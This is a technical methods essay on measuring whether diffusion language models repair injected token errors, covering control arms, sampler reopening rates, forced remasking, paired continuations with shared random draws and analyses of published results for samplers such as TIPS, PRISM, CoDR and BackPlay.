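Some tokens are hard to recover however the experimenter corrupts them. If "bread" is removed from "They sell fresh bread daily", the model could reasonably write "fruit" or "fish". A low repair rate at such positions reflects how little the context reveals about the original token.

A masked control arm measures how often the context is enough to produce the original token. The experimenter returns to the same intermediate state, masks the token instead of replacing it, and continues the run with the same sampler and number of passes. The result is the share of original tokens that come back.

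Suppose the original token returns in 65 of 100 runs where a wrong token replaced it. If it returns in 68 of 100 runs where a mask replaced it, the wrong token made little difference to the final token at that position, and most of the 35 failures would probably have happened anyway. If it returns in 95 of the masked runs, the wrong token prevented about 30 restorations. A wrong token can also help, since a wrong digit such as 8 at least indicates that the position should hold a number.

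The masking and replacement arms should use the same positions and be compared position by position. If 62 of the 68 tokens that return after masking also return after replacement, the model repaired 91% of the errors at positions where the context was sufficient. TIPS chose which tokens to hide, so the high share that came back unchanged cannot serve as a control for the errors that Zhang and colleagues injected.

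When the model made the error itself, the masked arm has the opposite meaning, because the token that returns is the mistake. The probability of 0.869 in the Sudoku test shows that the model would usually produce the same wrong digit if it refilled a single digit. With an injected error, a gap between the arms has two possible causes. First, the sampler has to fill a masked position before the run ends, but it may never reopen a position that holds a wrong token. Second, even if it reopens that position, the wrong token may already have changed the text around it.

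## Testing whether a low repair rate comes from the sampler

If a sampler never reopens a position, an error there will survive even when the model would give the right token a probability of 0.99. This sampler rigidity produces the same low repair rate as a model that would write the error again. An experimenter therefore has to measure how often the sampler reopened the edited positions before attributing a low rate to the model or the surrounding text.

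### Splitting the rate

For samplers that revise only by remasking, the repair rate under exact restoration is a product of two shares:

repair rate = reopening rate × return rate

The reopening rate is the share of injected errors whose position the sampler masks at least once. The return rate is the share of those reopened positions that end the run with the original token. This split doesn't apply to LLaDA2.1's own editing rule, which overwrites tokens without masking them.

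Suppose one sampler reopens 10 of 100 injected errors, and the model restores the original token in 9 of them. Another sampler reopens 90, and the model also restores 9. Both repair rates are 9%, but the first sampler left 90 errors untouched, and the model might have fixed many of them. With the second sampler, the model failed to restore the original token at 81 of the 90 reopened positions.

The sampler with the 90% return rate might not repair 90 errors if it reopened all 100. It may have selected those 10 positions because the model already assigned a much higher probability to another token there. If the model would restore the original token at only 40% of the other 90 positions, reopening all 100 would give 45 repairs (9 + 36).

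The rate of change can depend greatly on which tokens are remasked. In *CoDR*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had LLaDA solve coding problems, remasked some of its tokens along the way, and counted how many came back different. When they chose about 51 tokens per response at random, 0.21% changed. On the same model and problems, they also used a much more selective rule, which judging by its name reopens a token only when the model's top choice has changed. It remasked about 4 tokens per response, and 36% of them changed. These were LLaDA's own tokens, and most were probably fine, so a low rate of change isn't a failure here. But neither percentage describes how the model would treat tokens in general.

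### What decides whether a position reopens

LLaDA's standard sampler keeps tokens from earlier steps fixed, so its reopening rate is always zero. Fomenko, Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues (2026) note in *NAVIRA* that Dream's usual decoder does the same.

Samplers that do reopen tokens usually limit how often, to save computation and to avoid repeatedly changing the same tokens. *BackPlay* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) trains a small network on top of a frozen diffusion model to give each visible token an error score between 0 and 1. In its experiments with a one-billion-parameter model, the sampler ran a correction round every four steps. Each round remasked up to two tokens, starting with the highest-scoring and skipping any that scored below 0.75. If an experimenter injected eight errors at once, this sampler would need at least four rounds to reopen them all, even with perfect scores. If an error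 were injected three steps before the end, there might be no correction round left to reopen it.

BackPlay also keeps a cooldown list of recently remasked positions, which it won't reopen until newer entries push them off the list. The list is there because the scoring network may keep flagging a token that the model keeps writing back when nothing around it has changed. In a repair test, an error may therefore get one early chance to be corrected and then have to wait. The position counts as reopened, so the cooldown lowers the return rate. If the experimenter injects the error at a position already on the list, the cooldown lowers the reopening rate instead.

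*CORE* (Zhai, Mollah and colleagues, 2026) limits revisions even more tightly. Its sampler revises one token every eight steps, and only during the middle half of a 128-step run. It can therefore make only eight revisions on a canvas of 512 positions, and it cannot revise an error injected after step 96. In one of the paper's examples, LLaDA had written "result = = []" by step 21. CORE changed the extra equals sign to "list" at step 40, but could not change the brackets to produce the valid "list()" until step 48.

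Some samplers also write in blocks, often of 32 tokens, and don't return to a block after finishing it. RemeDi, the model in *Don't Settle Too Early*, gives a confidence score for each token along with its predictions and uses the scores to choose which tokens to remask. According to Yao, it ranks only the positions in the current block, so an error in a finished block would stay. CoDR, by contrast, revisits earlier blocks each time it completes a new one. Yao's own remasking rule can remask a position at most three times, and at most half of the eligible positions in one step.

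An experimenter should therefore report these settings with the repair rate, along with the number of correction rounds that remained after the injection.

### Confidence in which token?

Many samplers reopen positions where the model's confidence is low, but "confidence" can mean the probability of the most probable token or the probability of the token shown in the draft. Suppose the lamp problem's draft shows an 8 where the 9 should be, and the model gives 9 a probability of 0.95 and 8 a probability of 0.03. A rule that reopens positions where the most probable token's probability is below 0.9 will leave the 8 in place, because the probability of 9 is above that threshold.

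Checking the token shown is better, but the resulting probability still may not mean much. The 8 is in the model's input when it predicts that position, and ordinary masked training doesn't prepare it for that.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, define a cleaner score for their method, PRISM. It is the probability of the shown token once its own position is masked:

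score at position i = p(original token at i is the one shown | the canvas with position i masked)

In "I eat a apple strudel", the word "a" gets a low score because, once it is masked, the rest of the sentence makes "an" or "the" more likely. A valid token can also score low if many others would fit, like "school" in "I ... to school" while the verb is still masked. Remasking a valid token does little harm, but it uses some of the budget.

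Computing this score directly takes a separate pass for every visible token. PRISM instead trains a small extra output to estimate all the scores in one pass. During training, the model fills some masked positions in a known text, and each filled token gets the label 1 if it matches the original and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a filled token matches with probability q in a given context. The expected loss for a score g is then −q log g − (1 − q) log(1 − g), which is smallest when g = q. With enough data, the estimate should therefore approach q even if the model that filled the masks was poor.

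PRISM corrected 19 of 26 syntax errors on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. A second result is more informative about rigidity. Kim and colleagues used the tuned model only to choose which tokens to remask, while an ordinary LLaDA model without the extra training generated the text. The share of problems solved rose from 23.2% to 34.1%, so the untuned model could evidently do better when something else chose the tokens to remask.

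However, the score checks one position at a time, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it can't fully capture global errors such as faulty reasoning. If a draft has a wrong 8 and then reads "8 x 2 = 16", the rest of the text supports the 8, so the 8 may get a high score.

A sampler can also fail to benefit from good quality scores because of how it chooses which tokens to revise. Fomenko and colleagues observed that PRISM tends to pick the same lowest-scoring positions repeatedly, including valid but unusual words. NAVIRA instead draws positions at random, with weights proportional to exp(−s/τ), where s is the token's raw quality score and τ controls the randomness. If three tokens have scores of 0, 1 and 2, τ is 1 and the budget is one token, their chances of being picked are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Under PRISM's rule they would be 100%, 0% and 0%, so an injected error with the second-lowest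 score would not be revised until the lowest-scoring token improved.

CORE instead picks the 32 visible positions where the model's top two tokens are closest in probability, masks them all together, and revises the position whose original token is least probable given the tokens still visible. On MBPP, another coding benchmark, this raised LLaDA's accuracy from 15.6% to 24.8%. Choosing positions at random gave 16.6%, and choosing them only by how close the top two tokens were gave 17.4%. Masking 64 positions at once was worse than masking 32, which Zhai and colleagues attribute to the loss of context needed to judge the tokens.

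### Saved scores and injected tokens

Some samplers save a token's probability when they write it and use it later. One version of ReMDM, for example, favours tokens with low saved probabilities for remasking. Zhai and colleagues argue that these probabilities become outdated, because a token can look likely in a sparse early draft but wrong once the rest of the text is filled in. When they added this version of ReMDM to LLaDA, accuracy on MBPP fell slightly under one filling rule (15.6% to 15.2%) and sharply under another (21.2% to 14.8%).

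Saved values can make a repair test misleading. Suppose the sampler saved a probability of 0.98 for the original 9, and the experimenter changes the 9 to an 8 without updating the saved value. This ReMDM version will then rarely reopen the 8, because the saved value is high. CoDR reopens a token when its current probability, computed with the position masked, has fallen below the saved one, so if the 8's current probability is 0.03, CoDR will reopen it immediately. If the experimenter instead saves the 8's own early probability of, say, 0.02, the current probability is not below the saved one and CoDR will not reopen the 8.

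Neither choice is obviously right, because the sampler never wrote the 8 in the normal way, so any saved value for it is partly made up. The experimenter should at least report which value the sampler used, and preferably try both.

### The Code Revision Benchmark

The most detailed figures on finding and fixing injected errors come from the Code Revision Benchmark in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*. The benchmark takes correct programs from HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions, and replaces one to five tokens with others of the same kind. An operator becomes another operator, a number or truth value becomes another of the same type, and a name becomes another name from the same part of the program. Each replacement has the same number of tokens as the original. The benchmark then runs the altered programs and keeps only those that fail their tests, which removes harmless changes.

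The researchers gave these programs to three diffusion models. At each refinement step, the sampler remasked every position where the model's most likely token had a probability below 0.9. The table shows the results for programs with one error and with five.

| Model | Errors | Confidence gap | Top-1 hit | Top-5 hit | Pass@1, 1 step | Pass@1, 2 steps | Pass@1, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
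| Dream (7B) | 1 | 0.578 | 9.4% | 59.0% | 77.6% | 74.5% | 73.2% |
| Dream (7B) | 5 | 0.529 | 7.6% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 65.3% | 64.4% |
| LLaDA (8B) | 1 | 0.235 | 17.8% | 77.0% | 55.2% | 58.7% | 59.6% |
| LLaDA (8B) | 5 | 0.191 | 16.2% | 83.3% | 28.0% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Open-dCoder (0.5B) | 1 | 0.106 | 14.7% | 50.9% | 14.3% | 23.0% | 25.1% |
| Open-dCoder (0.5B) | 5 | 0.093 | 34.8% | 79.5% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 7.4% |

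The confidence gap is the average confidence at clean positions minus the average at wrong ones. A top-1 hit means the least confident position held an error, and a top-5 hit means at least one of the five least confident positions did. Pass@1 is the share of programs that passed their tests after refinement.

With one error, Dream had the worst top-1 hit rate but the best Pass@1. Both can be true because a threshold reopens every position with confidence below 0.9, so the error doesn't need to have the lowest confidence. The reopening rate depends on the share of errors below 0.9, which the paper doesn't report. The paper attributes the failures largely to confidence that doesn't pick out the errors. That is plausible, but the figures can't show how many failures came from errors that were never reopened, how many from errors that were refilled wrongly, and how many from correct tokens that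 were replaced with wrong ones. Dream's decline from 77.6% to 73.2% over further steps suggests that some came from replacing correct tokens.

The paper also gives two versions of its update rule. In the main text, a position with confidence above the threshold takes the model's most probable token, so a confident 9 would replace the 8. In the appendix, a visible token at such a position stays, so the 8 would remain even if the model were equally confident in 9. The paper elsewhere describes such tokens as fixed, which suggests that the experiments used the appendix's version. Anyone repeating the test should check the code, because the split into reopening and return rates applies only to the appendix's version.

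The models might have done badly because the programs were unlike their own. To check, the researchers made a single change to HumanEval programs that each model had written correctly. LLaDA fixed 55.0% of its programs after one step and 58.0% after four, Dream fixed 52.8% and 42.7%, and Open-dCoder fixed 20.3% and 33.6%. All three models still left many programs unfixed, so unfamiliar code can't be the whole explanation.

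The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of Open-dCoder, one only on masked tokens and the other also on random wrong tokens left visible. On HumanEval programs with one changed name, the confidence gap was 0.166 for the mask-only version and 0.311 for the other. Across all four sets of programs and all numbers of errors, average Pass@1 after four steps was 15.0% for the original model, 14.8% for the mask-only version and 22.5% for the version also trained on wrong tokens. But when the chance of replacing a visible token during training rose above about 0.7, the top-5 hit rate began to fall, and eventually so did Pass@1.

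These comparisons used the same sampler, but the reopening rate also depends on the model because a confidence rule uses the model's probabilities. Training may also have improved what the model wrote in reopened positions, and Pass@1 doesn't separate that improvement from the effect of any change in reopening.

### Forcing the position open

The most direct test for rigidity is to mask the edited position by hand. The experimenter injects the error, lets the run continue for a chosen number of passes, masks that position, and lets the sampler finish. If the number of passes is zero, the model never processes the error, and the test is the same as the masked control arm described earlier.

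Suppose LLaDA's standard sampler repairs none of 100 injected errors. The experimenter repeats the runs but masks each edited position after one pass, and the model restores 85 of the original tokens. Those 85 errors survived in the ordinary runs because the sampler did not let the model change them. If the model restores only 10, this restriction explains few of the failures at that point in the run.

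The experimenter also needs to mask the original token at the same step in the clean runs and count how often it comes back. If it returns in 88 of 100 clean runs, a repair rate of 85% is about as high as anyone could expect.

The sampler's schedule and its order of operations can both spoil the test. A sampler that fills a fixed number of positions per pass may have no slot left for the extra mask. BackPlay handles this by moving its clock back in proportion to the number of tokens it remasks, and Zhai and colleagues adjust how many positions the sampler fills afterwards. PRISM finds bad tokens and predicts new ones in the same pass, so the bad tokens are still in the context for those predictions. A forced remasking test should instead mask the bad tokens and then run the model again, as NAVIRA does.

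### Reading the prediction without changing the run

The experimenter can also check what the model would write without changing the run. At each step, the experimenter copies the canvas, masks the edited position in the copy, runs the model on it once, and records the probabilities of the original and injected tokens. If the 9 has a probability above 0.9 for ten steps in a row while the 8 stays on the canvas, the sampler is preventing the repair.

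This takes one extra pass per step for each error. CoDR checks every visible token in only two passes, by masking all the odd-numbered positions and then all the even-numbered ones. This works well enough for choosing tokens to remask, but it can mislead in a test of one token. In "16 - 3 - 4 = 9, and 9 x 2 = 18", the first 9 is the seventh token. Masking the odd positions also hides the 16, the 3 and the 4, while the second 9 and the 18 stay visible. The model would then have to rely on the prompt and the multiplication, so the result would be weak evidence of whether it could redo the subtraction from the draft.

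### Changing the sampler while the model stays frozen

A third option is to start from the same canvas, with the error in place, and finish the run with a different sampler. If the repair rate rises while the model's weights stay the same, the old sampler was limiting it.

Several studies have changed the sampler in this way, but they measured accuracy rather than the repair of injected errors. Liu and colleagues tested a frozen, fine-tuned LLaDA on grade-school mathematics problems, writing three tokens per step. It scored 61.3% without remasking, 66.6% when the sampler remasked tokens at random, and 70.8% when the sampler used BackPlay's error scores to choose which tokens to remask. Random remasking averaged 75 passes per problem and BackPlay averaged 66, so the advantage of the error scores didn't come from extra computation.

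Shibaev and colleagues trained a sampler, ReMaRL, while keeping LLaDA frozen. ReMaRL is a policy with about 0.3 million parameters that learns which tokens to fill, keep or remask. It scored higher than the other policies they compared, at limits of 4 to 32 model calls on mathematics and 8 to 16 on code. Training rewards it only for correct final answers, not for fixing wrong tokens that don't affect the answer. It could therefore have high accuracy but a modest repair rate.

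A new sampler that brings no improvement is harder to interpret, because it may also be reopening the wrong positions. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* fine-tuned a 16-billion-parameter LLaDA model on short list-editing tasks, some of which have many valid answers. On those tasks, turning on remasking raised accuracy from 46% to 62% for the version trained on visible errors, but lowered it from 47% to 45% for the version trained only on masks. Testing only the mask-trained version might have suggested that leaving remasking off did no harm. Forced remasking avoids this problem because the experimenter already knows where the error is.

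### When the error comes back

Sometimes the model writes the 8 again even when the experimenter forces the sampler to let it change that position. In that case, the sampler isn't the only thing preventing a repair at that step. It may still be why the error became hard to repair, because it kept the 8 visible while the model wrote other text to match.

Masking the edited position at different times helps to show whether this happened. Suppose the 9 returns in 90 of 100 runs when the experimenter masks the position immediately, but in only 35 when the experimenter masks it ten passes later. In the clean runs, the 9 returns 95 times after being masked at that same late step. If the model reads only the prompt and the canvas, the difference between 35 and 95 has to come from other positions, because this position is masked in both sets of runs. DiffusionGemma needs separate treatment, since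 a token there can still have an influence after it is no longer visible. If the 9 had returned in only 35 runs even with immediate masking, the more likely explanation would be that the draft never gave the model enough information to recover it.

The late test can't show which other tokens changed, or whether they changed because the model used the 8 directly or used something else that had already changed.

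## Testing whether a repaired error changed other tokens

Paired continuations can show whether an error changed other tokens before the model repaired it.

### Running a pair

In the lamp problem, suppose the canvas reads "16 - 3 - 4 = 9, and" followed by masks. The experimenter saves a copy of everything the sampler will use from this point on. This always includes the canvas and the number of passes left, and for some samplers also saved probabilities or a list of positions on cooldown. The experimenter then changes the 9 to an 8 in one version, runs both versions to the end, and records any spillover at each step and both answers.

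A comparison between clean and corrupted text has to keep everything else the same. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this by giving both members of each pair the same masked positions, denoising schedule and number of steps, so that only the visible text differs.

The comparison should include positions that were still masked at the time of the edit, such as the product in this example, because the model will predict them with the 8 in its input.

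Tokens elsewhere can change even if the model didn't use the 8 as context. Many samplers fix how many positions are visible after each step, so if the sampler hides the error, it has to show another position instead. In TIPS, the visibility probabilities of all positions must add up to a number set by the schedule. If the edit lowers the probability at its own position from 0.75 to 0.15, the other probabilities have to rise by a total of 0.6. Another token may then appear a step earlier and change what follows. The output still depends on the draft token in this case, but through the sampler's choice of positions. To exclude this effect, the experimenter can record the show-or-hide decisions from the clean run and impose them on every position except the edited one in the edited run.

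### Sharing the random draws

TIPS draws a random number to decide whether each position is visible, so two runs can diverge even without an edit. Suppose a position has a probability of 0.60 of being visible in the clean run and 0.62 in the edited run. If each run draws its own random number, the two decisions will differ about 48% of the time. If both runs use the same random number, the decisions will differ only when it falls between 0.60 and 0.62, which happens 2% of the time.

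This technique is called common random numbers. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses it to compare rules for deciding how many responses to sample from a language model. Two of its rules should make the same decisions at one setting, and their results there match exactly. An experimenter testing repair can run a similar check by replacing the 9 with another 9. If the drafts then differ, something besides the edit differs between the runs.

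Starting both runs with the same seed may not give each position the same random numbers in both. If the program draws numbers only for visible positions, and the edited run has one more visible position than the clean run, every later draw goes to a different position. It is safer to draw a number for every position at every step, whether or not the sampler needs it. Shibaev and colleagues add random noise to each position's score in the ReMaRL sampler before keeping the top k, so the experimenter could apply the same approach there by giving each position the same noise in both runs.

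The robotics study *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) shows that a single unseeded source of randomness can make repeated runs disagree. Its simulator was deterministic, but the policy controlling the robot sampled its actions. Three runs from the same seed gave inconsistent outcomes for between 39% and 60% of seeds. When the researchers also seeded the policy's sampling, three runs agreed for all 100 seeds tested.

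A pair with shared draws shows only what the edit changed under those draws. With different draws, the model might have repaired the 8 before it wrote the product, so the experimenter should repeat each pair with several seeds.

### A clean-against-clean noise floor

If the runs can't share their draws, the experimenter needs to know how often two clean runs differ. Suppose the product differs between the clean and edited runs in 30 of 100 problems. The experimenter then continues the clean copy again with new draws, and the product differs between the two clean runs in 22 problems. This 22% is the noise floor, so the edit adds about 8 differences per 100 problems. The experimenter can't tell which of the 30 problems those are, as they could with shared draws.

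The robotics study makes a similar correction. It measures the share of failures that an intervention turns into successes, then subtracts the share that succeed when researchers rerun the same episodes without it. Its results also suggest measuring this rerun success rate alongside the edited runs, because the success rate without any intervention varied by 14.5 percentage points over eleven rounds with identical code. Chance alone would have produced a spread of about 9.

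### The TIPS corruption experiment

Zhang and colleagues ran clean and corrupted continuations with LLaDA and both versions of TIPS. They allowed 32 passes per response and edited the canvas three quarters of the way through, which left eight passes on the full canvas. The two-block version spends 16 passes on each block, so an edit left four passes in the same block. After an edit in the first block, TIPS ran another 16 passes on the second block but could no longer change the first. The last pass on the full canvas or on a block only fills masks, so an error had seven chances to be reopened on the full canvas and three in either block.

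Zhang and colleagues tested each response with one, two, four and eight random wrong tokens. The sets were nested, so the two-error version contained the error from the one-error version plus another. To use the same responses throughout, they kept only those with a correct original answer and at least eight visible tokens that they could replace. This left 1,047 responses for the full canvas, 1,095 for the first block and 948 for the second, where 147 responses had too few such tokens.

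The table gives accuracy loss and excess drift in percentage points. Accuracy loss is the difference in accuracy from the clean continuation. Excess drift is how much more often unedited tokens ended up different from the original response.

| Where the errors went | Errors | Original token restored | Accuracy loss | Excess drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full canvas | 1 | 42.50% | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Full canvas | 2 | 42.50% | 1.53 | 0.13 |
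| Full canvas | 4 | 43.79% | 2.96 | 0.24 |
| Full canvas | 8 | 46.41% | 5.64 | 0.47 |
| First block | 1 | 76.53% | 3.20 | 0.16 |
| First block | 2 | 75.39% | 2.83 | 0.23 |
| First block | 4 | 71.80% | 5.57 | 0.58 |
| First block | 8 | 66.55% | 6.85 | 1.05 |
| Second block | 1 | 66.35% | 1.37 | 0.11 |
| Second block | 2 | 65.14% | 2.43 | 0.21 |
| Second block | 4 | 63.79% | 5.17 | 0.39 |
| Second block | 8 | 57.23% | 11.60 | 0.82 |

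With one error, the first block had both the highest restoration rate and the largest loss of accuracy. Apart from the differences in responses and remaining passes, the blocks differ in that only errors in the first can affect a later block. When the first block ended, 257 of its 1,095 single errors remained, and they stayed in the model's context throughout the second block. This may explain the larger loss in the first block, though the experiment doesn't test it.

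The full-canvas results avoid the problem of different responses. The restoration rate was slightly higher with eight errors per response than with one, but the accuracy loss grew from 0.76 to 5.64 points. Much of that growth is due to the number of errors left in each response, which averaged 0.6 when there was one error to repair and 4.3 when there were eight. A repair rate can therefore rise even when the finished text contains more errors.

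### How much of the accuracy loss is noise

The clean continuations ended with 9 wrong answers on the full canvas, 19 for the first block and none for the second. The paper calls the clean and corrupted states matched, but its description of the experiment doesn't specify whether the two continuations share random draws. In the first block, 35 correct answers were lost with one error but only 31 with two, even though the two-error version contains the same first error, which suggests that chance played some part.

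The loss is also a net figure, since an edited run may be right where the clean run was wrong. Yao compares two correction rules on grade-school mathematics and reports changes in both directions. The new rule fixed 56 answers and broke 35, for a net gain of 21. McNemar's test uses only the answers that changed. If changes in either direction were equally common, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.04.

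Zhang and colleagues give only totals for the corruption experiment, but these limit how many answers the error could have broken and fixed. On the full canvas, one error raised the number of wrong answers from 9 to 17. If the error broke 8 answers and fixed none, the test gives a probability of 0.008. If it fixed all 9 answers that the clean run got wrong and broke 17 others, the probability is 0.17. The full-canvas loss could therefore be a clear effect or within the range of chance.

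The losses in the two blocks are more certain. In the first block, wrong answers rose from 19 to 54, and even the least favourable split gives a probability below 0.001. In the second block, no clean answer was wrong, so the error broke 13 answers and fixed none, with a probability of about 0.0002. However, all these results come from one trained policy of each kind and one evaluation seed.

### Changes at untouched positions

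The drift figures are more direct evidence that errors changed other tokens. With one error in the first block, 0.30% of the untouched tokens ended up different from the original response, compared with 0.14% in the clean continuations. Nearly half of the changes would therefore have happened without the error, leaving an excess of 0.16 percentage points. The schedule makes about 90 of the block's 128 positions visible at the time of the edit, so the excess is at most one additional changed token for every seven responses.

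The excess was positive in all twelve conditions, and it grew with the number of errors in each set of responses. This makes it very unlikely that the errors affected only their own positions. But the twelve results aren't independent, because the same responses and many of the same errors appear in several of them.

The drift figure covers only positions that were already visible when the error was inserted. For an edit in the first block, it leaves out about 38 masked positions in that block and all 128 in the second. The model filled these positions with the error in its input, so they are the most likely to have depended on it. In the lamp problem, the drift figure would not count a product that changed from 18 to 16, because the product's position was still masked when the error was inserted. This may be why accuracy fell by 3.2 points while the drift figure rose by only 0.16.

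The count also compares only finished texts, and the result depends on how it is averaged. With eight errors in the second block, the excess was 0.82 points when every token was weighted equally and 1.21 points when every response was weighted equally, so responses with fewer countable tokens evidently drifted more.

### How many restored tokens came with a wrong answer

The published totals don't show whether the wrong answers came from responses where the model restored the token or from those where it didn't. With one error in the first block, the model restored 838 tokens and left 257 errors unrestored, and 54 answers were wrong. If R is the number of restored tokens, W the number of wrong answers and N the number of responses, then the number of responses with both a restored token and a wrong answer lies between these limits:

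max(0, R + W − N) ≤ restored and wrong ≤ min(R, W)

R + W − N is 838 + 54 − 1,095 = −203, so the lower limit is 0. The upper limit is 54. The next table shows three splits that all fit the published totals.

| Wrong answers among the 838 restored | Wrong answers among the 257 not restored | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 54 (21.0%) | Errors cost answers only when they stayed |
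| 41 (4.9%) | 13 (5.1%) | Restoring the token made little difference to the answer |
| 54 (6.4%) | 0 (0%) | The damage happened elsewhere, despite the restoration |

The last split is hard to believe, since it would mean that errors left in place never led to a wrong answer. The other two are plausible. The same calculation gives a range of 0 to 17 for the full canvas and 0 to 13 for the second block, so those totals don't show which split is correct either.

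Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for responses in which the model restored the token and those in which it didn't. Anyone with the saved runs could compare clean and edited accuracy within each group. The clean runs are needed because 19 of the first block's clean continuations were also wrong. Suppose the 838 responses with a restored token had 41 wrong answers after the edit and 12 in the clean runs. The error would then have reduced the number of correct answers by 29, even though the model restored the original token. If both counts were about 12, there would be no sign of lasting harm in that group.

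This would still not show what effect restoring the token had. The model probably restores tokens more often where the surrounding text makes them obvious, and an error there may do less damage whether or not it is repaired. To measure the effect of restoration, the experimenter has to control it, by holding the wrong token in place or removing it at a chosen step.

With eight errors per response, the published figures can't be used to separate responses in which all eight were restored from the rest. The 5,830 restored tokens in the first block could include up to 728 fully restored responses, or none. This is another reason to inject one error at a time.

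### Tokens that TIPS hides and then returns

Temporarily masking a token can also affect other positions. Most of the tokens that TIPS masks during ordinary generation come back unchanged. On average, a masked position became visible again after about two to three passes on the full canvas and a little over one pass in the two-block version. Some of these tokens are special tokens, such as end-of-text markers, which are easy to predict. But even if every special token came back unchanged, at least 89.8% of the ordinary tokens did too on the full canvas with 32 passes.

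Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding an unreliable token may help the model predict other positions, even if the token later returns unchanged. In the lamp problem, hiding a doubtful 9 for one pass would make the model compute the product from "16 - 3 - 4" and the prompt. They also offer the simpler explanation that TIPS draws its decisions at random and so hides some tokens for no particular reason.

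The published schedule requires some positions to be masked after every step except the last, so even a policy that ignored the tokens and picked positions at random would hide some visible ones. In the two-block version with 32 passes, random selection would hide about 36% of the visible tokens at each decision, and TIPS hid 34%. On the full canvas, random selection would hide about 35%, and TIPS hid 18%. Sampling noise could therefore account for nearly all of the hiding in the two-block version, but the full-canvas version keeps tokens visible much more often than random selection would.

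It may still matter which tokens TIPS hides. In a separate test of the two-block version with 16 passes, Zhang and colleagues hid the same number of new tokens at one decision but chose them at random. They tried this for six different decisions in the run. Accuracy fell for four, by up to 2.1 points, and rose by less than 0.2 points for the other two.

The ability to remask helps overall. On 1,024 validation problems, the full-canvas version with 32 passes scored 56.2%. Switching off remasking lowered this to 44.5%, but that policy had learned to rely on remasking. A policy trained without it from the start scored 47.8%. This retrained policy trailed the full-canvas version by 0.8 points with 16 passes and by 6.9 points with 64. Shibaev and colleagues found a larger gap for ReMaRL with eight passes on grade-school mathematics, where retraining without remasking lowered accuracy from 50.0%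 to 38.3%.

These comparisons don't show that hiding tokens helps other positions, because switching off remasking also prevents the model from replacing tokens. On the full canvas with 32 passes, TIPS hid tokens about 615 times per response, and about 40 of those times the position ended up with a different token. These replacements are a small share of the total, but they might account for the whole benefit.

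Yao came closer to separating the two effects by comparing three ways of handling suspicious tokens in LLaDA2.1, using a fixed rule to pick them out. Accuracy was 89.4% when the tokens were overwritten immediately, 90.0% when they were masked and refilled in the same step, and 91.1% when they stayed masked until a later step. Neither increase was statistically significant on its own. Waiting lets the model predict other positions without the suspicious token, but it also provides more context for refilling the masked position, so either could explain the second increase. A direct test would use two copies of the canvas, hiding a token for one pass in one copy and leaving it visible in the other. It would then put the same token back by hand and compare the other positions in the two copies.

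## Separating use from override by timing and blocking exposure

If an injected error disappears after one pass and the rest of the text comes out the same, either the other positions didn't depend on that token or the error was removed before it could affect them. Paired continuations under the ordinary sampler can't distinguish these cases, because the sampler determines how long the error stays. The experimenter can instead set how long it stays, and can also control which positions have access to the token and whether the original token ever appears on the canvas.

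The five interventions below are meant to distinguish an unused token from an override, in which the model replaces a token after other predictions have used it. In the lamp problem, the canvas again reads "16 - 3 - 4 = 9, and" followed by masks, and in the clean run the model then writes "9 x 2 = 18".

### Holding the error in place

The experimenter changes the 9 to an 8 and stops the sampler from masking or replacing it for h passes. After that, the sampler treats the 8 like any other visible token. The experimenter must also hold the 9 in the clean copy for h passes. The experimenter then repeats the pair with different values of h.

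Holding a token can change the text even when the token is right. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* froze each position once the model clearly favoured one token there, without injecting any errors. Perplexity rose from 23.8 to 38.7, and only 28.9% of tokens matched the ordinary run. That test froze 92% of the tokens, so holding one should do far less harm. But if the clean copy is run without a hold, the experimenter will attribute the hold's effects to the error.

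Spillover should rise with h if other positions use the token, because a longer hold gives more of them the chance to use it, and should stay the same if none do. The illustrative experiment below compares a linking word, such as the "and" in the lamp problem, with a subtotal, such as the 9, using 200 pairs in each arm. Standard errors, √(p(1 − p)/200), are in brackets.

| Passes held | Spillover from the linking word | Spillover from the subtotal |
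|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% (1.4) | 4% (1.4) |
| 2 | 4% (1.4) | 11% (2.2) |
| 4 | 5% (1.5) | 23% (3.0) |

After one pass, the two tokens look equally harmless, with spillover in 8 of 200 pairs for each. Because the runs in each pair share random draws, all of those differences come from the edit.

At two passes, the linking word's rate is still 4%, while the subtotal's has risen by 7 points, with a standard error of 2.6 for the difference. At four passes, the subtotal's rate has risen by 19 points (standard error 3.3), which is very unlikely to be chance. The linking word's rate has risen by 1 point (standard error 2.1), which is consistent with either no effect or a rise of up to about 5 points. Halving that standard error would take 800 pairs per arm. These standard errors treat the arms as separate samples. If all the arms use the same 200 problems, the experimenter should compare them problem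 by problem.

The rise for the subtotal doesn't show that any one position came to depend more on the subtotal. If each pass had an independent 4% chance of spillover, the chance would be 7.8% over two passes and 15.1% over four. The figures in the table are higher, as they would be if changed tokens then changed others. But the 4% is uncertain, and a true rate of 5.4% would give about 20% after four passes.

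Other positions may have used the token even if spillover doesn't grow with h. Spillover of 20% at every h above 0 would mean that they had used it by the end of the first pass. *Supportive Token Revealing for Fast Diffusion Language Model Decoding* (2026) gives some reason to expect such speed. When its sampler revealed tokens that many uncertain positions were already attending to, the remaining masked positions quickly shifted their attention to those tokens. The baseline is an arm with h = 0, in which the experimenter puts the 9 back before the model runs. With shared draws, its spillover should be exactly zero.

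The weakness of holding is that it creates drafts the sampler would never produce. If the sampler normally removes the 8 after one pass, the model doesn't ordinarily read a canvas where the 8 has stood for four passes. The 4% is therefore the rate for ordinary runs, and the 23% is the effect a longer exposure would have. The experimenter should measure how long errors last without a hold and include that duration as one of the values of h.

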